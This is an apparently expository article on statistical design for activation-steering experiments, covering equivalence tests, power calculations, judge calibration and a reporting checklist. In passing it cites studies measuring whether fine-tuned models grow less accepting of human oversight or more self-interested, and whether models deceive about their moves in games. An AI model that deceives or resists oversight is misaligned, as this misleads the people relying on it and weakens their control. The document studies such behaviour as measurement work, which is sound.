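Steering can damage a model's output. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Yang and colleagues found that increasing steering strength generally increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so finding no damage at one strength doesn't rule it out at a higher one.

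Steering can also do other kinds of damage while the text stays coherent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour often changes many others. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty with one method lowered its score by 16 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

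Without an agreed limit on acceptable change, almost any change can be called small. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) calls the changes in accuracy minimal and typically below 5%, but accuracy on MMLU changed by as much as 8.5 points for one of the six models and 12.3 points for another. A third model scored 22% without steering, no better than guessing among four answers, so MMLU could hardly have shown any damage to it.

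### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test assumes that the true difference is at least some margin m, in either direction, until the data show otherwise. The experimenter chooses m beforehand so that any smaller difference is too small to matter. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss of m or more and the other to rule out a gain of m or more. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m. The probability of falsely claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once.

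A non-inferiority test rules out only a loss as large as m, so it succeeds if the lower end of the 90% interval for the change in score is above −m. When high scores are bad, the upper end must be below m instead. For example, *SafeStart* (2026), which tests a cheaper way of running language models, requires the upper end of the 90% interval for the change in the rate of harmful answers to be below 3 percentage points.

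A non-inferiority test usually suits coherence, because an improvement from steering is acceptable. An equivalence test suits traits that shouldn't change in either direction, such as the refusal rate when the aim is only to make a model funnier.

A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. None of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all four passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

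### How many prompts a 3-point margin needs

Take a margin of 3 points and the same standard deviation of 20. The equivalence test succeeds if the average difference is at least 1.645 standard errors inside both margins. If the true difference is zero, chance can push the average too far in either direction. For 80% power, each direction may account for a 10% chance of failure, which corresponds to a z value of 1.28. In a non-inferiority test only a low average causes failure, so that direction can take the full 20%, and the z value is 0.84:

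n_equivalence = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 20² / 3² ≈ 381

n_non-inferiority = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 20² / 3² ≈ 275

Both numbers depend on steering having exactly no effect on coherence. The next table shows how they change if it has a small effect.

| True difference (steered minus unsteered) | Prompts for equivalence | Prompts for non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 620 | 155 |
| 0 | 381 | 275 |
| −1 | 620 | 619 |
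| −2 | 2,474 | 2,474 |

A true loss of 1 point leaves only 2 points between the true value and the margin, so the non-inferiority test needs more than twice as many prompts as it would with no loss. If an experimenter chose the sample size assuming no loss, the non-inferiority test would have about 51% power with 275 prompts, and the equivalence test about 61% with 381. Steering that changes the text will rarely leave coherence exactly unchanged, so it is safer to plan for a small loss.

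Claiming that steering did no damage on several measures requires every test to succeed, which lowers power, as it does with a panel of judges. If five independent measures each have 80% power, all five tests succeed only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 500 prompts for non-inferiority, even if steering had no effect on any of the measures.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies equivalence tests to models compressed to save memory. As with paired compliance labels, the number of questions needed depends on how often the two models differ in correctness, so the method also suits MMLU scores under steering. At a typical rate of disagreement for compressed models, Singh calculates that a 2-point margin requires 2,164 MMLU questions. But that calculation uses a z value of 0.84, which gives an equivalence test only 60% power. Reaching 80% would take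 about 3,000 questions.

Equal averages can also hide differences in individual answers. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on a set of mathematics problems, but 17.7% of the answers changed between right and wrong. A steering vector could similarly damage some responses and improve others, so an experimenter should report how many responses got much worse as well as the average.

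### Justifying the margin in advance

The reason for the margin can't come from the results, because an experimenter who has seen them can always pick a margin slightly wider than the interval. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and is smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. Neither reason is fully convincing. The standard deviation depends on which texts are in the test. And although two raters may easily differ by 5 points on one text, an average loss of 5 points over thousands of texts could still matter.

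*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart, so a difference of 5 would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. This is a better kind of argument because it ties the margin to a decision. The paper also repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers who disagree about the margin can still use the results.

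For steering, an experimenter could show people pairs of unsteered responses with known gaps in coherence and find the smallest gap at which they prefer the more coherent response. The margin for the average loss should be smaller than that gap, because an average loss of 3 points may mean that one response in ten lost 30 points.

If nobody set a margin beforehand, the experimenter can still report which differences the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this without calling the result equivalence. In one replication with 33 items, the estimated difference was −0.08 standard deviations, but the data excluded only differences of 0.43 or more, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests that allow a margin chosen after seeing the data.

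### Checking the measurement with null comparisons and positive controls

An equivalence test can also succeed because the judge doesn't notice damage. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) describes checks that help with this problem. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, varying the proportion that was harmful, then tested whether the models became more self-interested, less willing to accept human oversight or more willing to comply with harmful requests.

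The tests of self-interest and oversight each had 30 questions, all phrased six ways, and the test of harmful requests had 35 questions with one phrasing each. Another language model labelled the answers. Kaplan calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases, because treating every answer as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

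In the first check, a null comparison, each model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. Across 40 versions of the models, the two sets differed on self-interest by an average of 0.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, as expected by chance. The second check was a positive control, a change known to do harm. Training Qwen only on harmful advice lowered its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest by 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17) compared with training only on correct advice.

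Checking the measurement this way makes the null results easier to interpret. The table shows three of them for self-interest, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Within ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning on: 75% harmful advice against none | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | Yes |
| Qwen with reasoning off: 25% harmful advice against none | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | No |
| Llama: correct advice only against no training | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | No |

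None of these differences is significant, but only the first supports a claim of little or no change. That claim applies only to the configuration tested. When Kaplan switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, the model trained on 75% harmful advice scored 30 points below the one trained on correct advice.

Kaplan used the 5-point bound in planning but acknowledges that it wasn't formally fixed before the measurements. An earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), set its margin in advance, at 0.3 points on a 7-point scale. Kaplan had a judge rate answers to 220 prompts and compared each modified model with the average of two samples from the original. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 changed the score by +0.01 points (95% interval −0.10 to +0.12), which counts as equivalent because the whole interval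 is within the margin. A 3-bit version scored 0.70 points lower than the original.

That study goes further in its conclusion, describing the 4-bit model as indistinguishable from the original to within 0.3 points in every type of task. The samples, 60 prompts for code and 40 for each other type, are too small to support this. The 90% intervals reach about −0.38 for Chinese prose and +0.54 for hard problems, so neither type passes the equivalence test.

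Most of this method applies to steering unchanged. An experimenter can sample the unsteered model twice to get a null comparison, and can resample whole prompts with all their generations. Running the steering code at a strength of zero gives a second null comparison, which should show no difference from the unsteered model. A similar check in Kaplan's earlier study exposed two software bugs that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

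The positive control is more informative when its loss is close to the margin. Steering so strongly that the model writes gibberish shows only that the judge can detect gibberish. If shuffling a response's sentences lowers its score from human raters by 30 points, shuffling one unsteered response in ten creates an average loss of 3 points, and the judge's average score should fall by about that much.

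Kaplan also argues that a judge's blind spots cancel if it scores both versions of a model, and cites the null comparison as evidence. But the null comparison uses two samples of the same kind of text, so it can't reveal errors that appear only when the text changes. Steered text may well cause such errors, and finding them still requires human labels for the outputs of both versions.

### A change of judge in a study of steering resistance

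Researchers also report non-significant differences to show that a result doesn't depend on the judge. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward irrelevant topics and counted how often a model said it had gone wrong and then gave a better answer. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of responses, and four smaller models did it in less than 1%. Claude 4.5 Haiku graded the responses. Four other judges regraded 1,000 responses, and the researchers report no significant differences in the outcomes.

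The paper doesn't describe a test or give intervals for the differences, but the agreement rates allow a rough estimate of the smallest detectable difference. Judges agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether a response contained a restart, so they disagreed on 4% to 10% of responses. For paired labels, the smallest detectable difference between two judges' rates is about 2.80 × √(share of disagreements/n), or 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points with all 1,000 responses.

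For a single model, the sample could be as small as 100 responses, which raises the detectable difference to between 5.6 and 8.9 points. If two judges disagreed on only four of those responses, an exact test could not reach significance even if all four went the same way (p = .125). The sample also included every response with a restart, so these figures don't translate directly into rates for ordinary responses. Better evidence comes from the study's main comparison, in which all five judges found the most restarts in Llama-3.3-70B.

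The study also steered this model with vectors made from Wikipedia articles. The model restarted successfully in 3.6% of 278 responses, compared with 3.8% for the original vectors (p ≈ .9), and McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the behaviour isn't specific to how the vector is constructed. The behaviour does occur with both kinds of vector, but it may not be equally common, because the 95% interval for the new rate runs from 2.0% to 6.5%. A comparison of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.3 points or more, which is nearly as large as the original rate.

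### When no harmful output appears

Sometimes the steered model produces no harmful outputs at all. The usual standard error is then zero, but the true rate may not be. If each generation is harmful with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent generations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

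The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero harmful outputs in 300 generations therefore give an upper bound of about 1% on the true rate of harmful outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true rate of one in 1,000 has a 73% chance of producing no harmful outputs on a 313-prompt test.

An upper bound calculated from zero observed events is valid only if the generations are independent. McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering, which would give an upper bound of 0.04% on the restart rate. But those responses came from only 38 prompts. If restarts depend mainly on the prompt, the sample is effectively 38 prompts with no restarts, and up to 7.6% of other prompts could still cause them.

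The bound is also weaker if the judge misses harmful outputs. If it recognises only a share s of them, the chance that it flags a generation is about p × s, so the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × s). In one of Kaplan's drift experiments, the classifier flagged none of the answers to 194 medical questions as harmful, which gives a bound of 1.5%. But it recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful, so the bound should be about 2.0%. The model left another 46 questions unanswered, and the bound doesn't cover those.

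To show that the true rate is below 1%, an experimenter needs 299 generations with a perfect judge, 388 with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.77, and 598 with one whose sensitivity is 0.5. The experimenter can't estimate sensitivity from human labels in the same experiment if the steered model produced nothing harmful. Instead, the experimenter has to mix known harmful responses into the judge's input, preferably written in the style of the steered model, and count how many the judge flags.

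## Reporting the power analysis

Many papers on language models don't let readers work out what size of effect their experiments could have detected. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported any statistics. A power calculation helps readers only if they can repeat it, and for that they need the planned effect size, the assumed variances, the statistical test and the number of independent units.

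### Four published calculations

Four recent studies report their calculations in enough detail to check. None of them is a steering study, but the same questions arise in steering.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether 18 models misstate their chosen move in simple two-player games. They planned for 80% power, a 5% significance level and an effect size of 0.3, and used the pwr package in R to calculate that they needed 138 trials per condition. They ran 144 so that each of 48 orderings of the prompt could appear three times, and reported this departure from their registered plan.

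For two proportions, pwr measures the effect by Cohen's h, which is 2 arcsin √r₁ − 2 arcsin √r₂ for rates r₁ and r₂. Each transformed rate has a variance of about 1/n, so

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / h²

A one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, uses a critical value (z_α) of 1.645 and needs 138 trials per condition. A two-sided test uses 1.96 and needs 175. Taylor and Bergen don't say which kind they planned for, but 138 matches the one-sided tests in their results. A reader who assumed a two-sided test would conclude that the study was too small.

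The reported tests also use a continuity correction, which makes them slightly stricter and raises the required number of trials to roughly 150 to 156. For the effect of the games' rewards, Taylor and Bergen applied Holm's correction to two comparisons per model, and planning for its first step would require 175 trials even without the continuity correction. The trials in a condition share one game, so the calculation applies to that game and not to games in general.

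Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a psychological questionnaire in the role of real employees. They tabulate the smallest standardised difference each comparison could detect, before and after correcting for multiple tests. With 100 simulated respondents, the smallest detectable difference is 0.28 for a single test and 0.48 after correcting for comparisons between all 666 pairs of models. This format is useful because it shows readers how much the correction raises the threshold.

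The table also shows why authors should state the size of each family of tests. For changes to a respondent's described gender, role or education, the detectable difference is 0.50 at a significance level of .000032, which implies about 1,560 tests. But the text describes 3 attributes by 12 subscales, or 36 tests, which would make the detectable difference 0.40. The gender effect of 0.12 is smaller than either figure, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest treating it as directional. However, for a single contrast with 100 respondents, the 95% interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.08 to 0.32, so even the direction is uncertain.

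*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied how many times to repeat a prompt when checking which brands a model recommends. It measured effect size with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random score from one condition exceeds a random score from the other, minus the reverse probability. By convention, a delta of 0.474 or more is large. In simulations with one model, one prompt and five runs per condition, a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, detected an effect of 0.474 only 15% to 19% of the time. Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs.

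When the simulation pooled eight prompts and three models, five runs were almost certain to detect the same effect. A power figure for "five runs" therefore means little without a description of what else the test pools. Power also differs from reliability. On one set of 250 questions, answers differed so much between questions that one or two runs per question were enough to tell the questions apart reliably, but that result does not measure the power to detect a difference between two conditions.

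The paper corrects its first version, which reported power of 0.44 and 0.23 at five runs. Żatuchin later found that no code in the project computed those values. Publishing the code for a power calculation, including any random seed, lets others catch this kind of mistake.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how texts from differently trained models changed people's political attitudes. Their pilot had fewer than ten participants per condition, below a recommended minimum, so they took the effect size from an earlier study. That study had found that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. They converted this to a standardised difference d:

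d = ln(1.812) × √3/π ≈ 0.33

For 95% power, the program G*Power gave a total of 731 participants across five conditions, and they recruited 835.

Every step is reported, so a reader can see that the calculation doesn't match the hypotheses. It is for an overall test of whether the five conditions differ, but each of the three hypotheses compares only two conditions. With 146 people per condition, the power to detect a difference of 0.33 between two of them is about 80%, not counting any gain from adjusting for initial attitudes. The borrowed effect also measured personalisation, whereas the new study varied training. The three observed differences were 0.30, 0.03 and −0.01.

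### Power calculations in steering studies

At least two steering studies from 2026 discuss power. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) tests whether steering reduces a model's general ability more when its weights are stored in fewer bits. The researchers preregistered an equivalence margin of 0.03. A power analysis then showed that a single comparison had almost no chance of demonstrating equivalence at realistic sample sizes, so they registered a revised plan that pooled comparisons across models.

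If the margin is 0.03 and the standard error is above about 0.018, the 90% interval extends beyond the margin even when the observed difference is zero.

The study labels every single-model comparison "Inconclusive", as the plan required, and calls the pooled results descriptive because the planned pool of 12 is not yet complete. It still concludes that, for models of this size, steering degrades output equally with and without compression. The inconclusive verdicts don't support that claim of equivalence.

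*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) explains that its variance estimate comes from its own pilots, because an earlier paper had argued that sensitivity to steering differs from one sample to the next but gave no variance that others could use. The power calculation is based on this estimate instead of on the number of experimental cells. The pilots cover only chat, so the estimate may be too low if steering effects vary more when the model acts as an agent.

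Other sample size justifications in steering concern the examples used to build the vector. Braun used 250 pairs of examples for each vector and checked this number by comparing vectors built from random subsets with one built from 500 pairs. This comparison shows whether the vector is stable, but it doesn't determine how many prompts are needed to measure the vector's effect.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

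Some papers calculate power after the experiment, using the observed effect as if it were the true one. The result adds nothing to the p-value. If the estimate is z_obs standard errors from zero, its observed power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

Φ(z_obs − 1.96) + Φ(−z_obs − 1.96)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The p-value also depends only on z_obs, so each determines the other.

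| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| .80 | 6% |
| .50 | 10% |
| .20 | 25% |
| .05 | 50% |
| .005 | 80% |

A non-significant result always has an observed power below about 50%, so explaining the result by its low observed power is circular. Observed power is also a poor estimate of true power. If an experiment has a true power of 80%, the middle 95% of observed powers across repetitions would range from 13% to more than 99%.

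*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used 179 forecasting questions to test whether the biases of language models had spread to human forecasters. It estimated a coefficient of 0.023 with a standard error of 0.025, and reports 23% power at the observed effect size. That power figure is uninformative because it restates a one-sided p-value of about .18. The paper also reports 80% power to detect a coefficient of 0.063. This figure is useful because it depends on the standard error and not on the estimate, and readers can compare it with a coefficient that would matter.

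According to the same paper, detecting an effect as large as the observed one with 80% power would take about 500 questions. The usual formula gives about 1,300 if the new questions are no more informative than the old ones. Five hundred similar questions would give about 46% power.

The same circularity appears in *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to changes in their prompts. It calls a result underpowered if the minimum detectable effect is larger than the reported effect. At 80% power and a 5% significance level, this happens whenever the p-value is above about .005. By this definition, 36 of 87 results were underpowered. It would be more informative to count the results whose minimum detectable effect is larger than 0.02, the change below which the paper considers an effect unimportant. The paper discloses that this threshold was set after the first judge's results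 were known.

An experimenter who did no power analysis beforehand can still report what the design could detect. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an exercise-coaching app with 54 participants, states that it had no advance power analysis, but reports the effects detectable at that sample size: 0.39 standard deviations for changes within people and 0.78 for differences between two groups. Readers can see from these figures that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

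### Where the planned effect comes from

Researchers commonly set the planned effect to either the smallest difference that would matter or an estimate from earlier work. An earlier estimate suggests how large the effect might be, but not how large it has to be to matter.

Earlier estimates are also often too high. In the earlier example, the true effect is 5 points, the standard deviation is 20 and the experiment uses 25 prompts. If only significant results are published, the average published estimate will be about 10.2 points. An experimenter who plans for 10.2 points at 80% power will use 31 prompts, which gives about 28% power to detect the true effect. Reaching 80% power for the true effect takes 126 prompts. An experimenter who has no other source for the effect size could plan for the lower end of the earlier study's confidence interval, but if the estimate was barely significant,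 that end is close to zero and the required sample is impractically large.

Planning for the smallest difference that matters avoids this bias, but the choice of difference needs a reason. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) planned for a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which it translated into a loss of about a quarter of the model's persuasive effect. The authors admit that they have no scientific justification for the number and point out that a model that lost a quarter of its effect would still be very persuasive. Admitting this is more useful to readers than leaving the number unexplained, and the translation lets them judge whether the difference matters to them.

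Conventional labels such as "small" and "medium" are a weaker reason for choosing a planned effect. Taylor and Bergen had no strong expectations, so they chose 0.3 to detect small-to-medium effects. On their scale, this is a rise from 10% to about 21%, or from 50% to about 65%. Whether either rise is small depends on what is measured. A rise from 10% to 21% in compliance with harmful requests would be serious. Steering experimenters should therefore state the planned effect in points or percentages, and add the standardised value if their software needs it.

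For a humour vector, a blind comparison like the one suggested for coherence margins could show the smallest difference that readers notice. If the aim is to replace an instruction in the prompt, the relevant difference is how much the vector must outperform prompting to justify the extra work. Earlier estimates still help to check whether the experiment is worth running. If similar vectors have rarely moved scores by more than 3 points, an experiment designed to detect 10 will probably find nothing.

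### Stopping when the result becomes significant

Generating and judging another hundred responses takes little effort, so an experimenter may be tempted to test the data, add prompts if the result isn't significant, and test again. Each test is another chance of a false positive. When steering has no effect, testing at the 5% level at two equally spaced points gives a false positive about 8% of the time. The rate rises to 14% with five tests and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

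The usual remedy is to plan the interim tests and use stricter thresholds, so that the total chance of a false positive remains 5%. The table shows two standard designs, each with one test halfway through and another at the end, for the single-vector experiment that needed 227 prompts to detect 5 points.

| Design | Level at halfway | Level at the end | Maximum prompts | Chance of stopping early if the effect is 5 points |
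|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | None | .050 | 227 | 0% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | .005 | .048 | 229 | 21% |
| Pocock | .029 | .029 | 252 | 46% |

The O'Brien–Fleming design barely increases the maximum sample size and is a sensible default. The Pocock design suits experiments with expensive prompts or human labels, where stopping early saves more. With either design, an estimate from an experiment that stopped early tends to be too high, because experiments are more likely to stop early when their first results overstate the effect by chance.

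Anytime-valid methods allow testing after every prompt, with no fixed schedule. One such method works like a series of fair bets. The experimenter starts with a stake of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if steering has no effect. For scores from 0 to 100, the factor could be 1 + λd/100, where d is the paired difference and λ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. If steering has no effect, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the experimenter can claim an effect as soon as it does.

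*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) combines this idea with random human checks of a judge's verdicts. The method averages bets in both directions to produce an interval that can be updated continuously. In 200 simulated experiments with up to 3,000 tasks, the researchers checked the intervals after every task. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the experiments, compared with 99.5% for the anytime-valid intervals. However, the anytime-valid intervals were wider on average at the end.

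The guarantee holds only if tasks are drawn independently and the system doesn't change. In a steering experiment, it would fail if the experimenter changed the strength or the vector midway, or drew several prompts from one concept and treated them as independent. It also wouldn't hold if the experimenter tried several wordings of the judge's prompt and kept the one that gave a significant result.

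Updating the sample size partway through is safer if the update uses only the variance. An experimenter can calculate the standard deviation of the first 50 paired differences without looking at their average, and add prompts if the standard deviation is larger than the pilot estimated. This has little effect on the false positive rate.

### Software

G*Power and pwr cover standard tests, but they have no separate inputs for generation noise or judge noise, so the experimenter has to include both in the standardised effect. In the single-vector experiment, the variance of a paired difference was 722, so an effect of 5 points has a standardised size of 5/√722, or 0.186. Entering 0.186 in the power calculation for a paired t-test gives 229 prompts, close to the 227 from the formula.

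Simulation is more flexible for designs that don't match a standard test. The persuasion study that planned for an effect of 0.15 standard deviations used DeclareDesign, an R package. It planned for 90% power with 500 people per condition, assuming that participants' other characteristics would explain half the variance in the outcome. If they had explained none of it, power would have been about 66%, so a report should show power under more than one assumption.

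*How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces sk-power, an open-source Python library that simulates language model evaluations and estimates minimum detectable effects. Arawjo's evalstats analyses the scores afterwards.

### Where existing checklists differ

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* ends with a seven-item checklist for reporting results from judges. According to the checklist, researchers should state what quantity they estimate and whether they corrected the judge's errors, describe the human labels, report the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and explain which sources of randomness their intervals cover. They should weaken their claims if the judge's accuracy is poor or differs between the models compared.

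The published recommendations disagree on several points. For example, the checklist permits uncorrected results if authors label them as such, but Arawjo says authors must correct them. For steering, raw scores are adequate for a claim about how one named judge scores the outputs, but a claim about human judgement needs the correction.

The software engineering guidelines that Arawjo discusses recommend reporting the level of agreement between the judge and human raters. The seven-item checklist instead includes separate error rates for each model, which are more useful because agreement can be high even when a comparison is wrong.

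*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses bootstrap intervals throughout, while Arawjo advises against them for fewer than 100 items. Steering experiments often have fewer than 100 labelled prompts, so Arawjo's advice is safer for them.

The seven-item checklist covers analysis but not planning. It has no items for a planned effect size, a stopping rule, or the judge's exact version and prompt. Some steering papers already report the judge in detail. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) names its judge, gives the temperature, prints the prompts in full and repeats the scoring with two other judges. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) compares its judge with human labels on 250 random responses and describes both disagreements. The overall agreement of 99.2% would be more informative with separate figures for steered and unsteered responses.

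### A sample report

The following report describes an invented study, and all of its numbers are illustrative.

> The target was the mean change in human-rated humour (0–100) when a fixed vector is added to Model M at strength 4, across everyday advice requests. We chose the strength using 50 separate prompts. The unit of analysis was the prompt. The smallest change of interest was 5 points, because readers in a blind comparison did not notice smaller ones. In a 40-prompt pilot, the human paired differences had a standard deviation of 20 points and a squared correlation of 0.5 with the judge's differences. We used 600 prompts, with one generation per arm and one judge call per generation. Ten raters labelled both responses to 80 randomly chosen prompts. The minimum detectable effect was 4.7 points (corrected estimate, 80% power, two-sided 5% test), or 6.7 with a standard deviation of 25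 and a squared correlation of 0.3. The judge was Model X, version 2026-03-01, at temperature 0, and its prompt is in Appendix B. The registered plan specified one primary test and no interim tests. We excluded four unlabelled prompts for which the judge returned no score. The corrected effect was 6.1 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.6, standard error 1.8).

Readers can check the planned minimum detectable effect of 4.7 points from the reported values. With a squared correlation of 0.5, labelling 80 of the 600 prompts gives about the same precision as labelling 141 prompts without a judge, and 2.80 × 20/√141 is 4.7. The less favourable values, a standard deviation of 25 and a squared correlation of 0.3, are close to the ends of the pilot's 95% intervals. The achieved standard error of 1.8 is slightly larger than the planned 1.7 and corresponds to a minimum detectable effect of 5.0 points.

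### A checklist for steering experiments

The last column of the table shows whether the seven-item checklist asks for the same information.

| Item | What to report | In the seven-item checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | The difference estimated, its scale, the population of prompts, and whether the claim concerns human ratings or one judge's scores | Partly |
| Units | What a replication would draw again: prompts, concepts, random directions or judges | No |
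| Counts | Numbers of concepts, prompts, generations, judge calls, human labels and raters, by arm | Human labels only |
| Planned effect | The smallest effect of interest in raw units, and the reason for it | No |
| Variance sources | The value assumed for each variance and where it came from | Only those covered by the intervals |
| Judge | Model, version, temperature, full prompt and method of reading the score | No |
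| Calibration | How the labelled responses were chosen, and the judge's errors in each arm with intervals | Yes |
| Tests | The primary test, its level, whether it is one-sided, and any equivalence margin | No |
| Corrections | The size of each family of tests and the method used | No |
| Stopping rule | The planned number of prompts and any interim tests | No |
| Exclusions | The rule, when it was set, and the number removed from each arm | No |
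| Sensitivity range | The minimum detectable effect under less favourable variances | No |
| Achieved precision | The final standard error and confidence interval | Interval only |

If the analysis of a steering experiment drops incoherent responses, it removes mostly steered ones, and the steered responses that remain may come from prompts on which the vector happened to work well. Reporting the effect with and without the excluded responses shows how much the conclusion depends on the exclusion rule.
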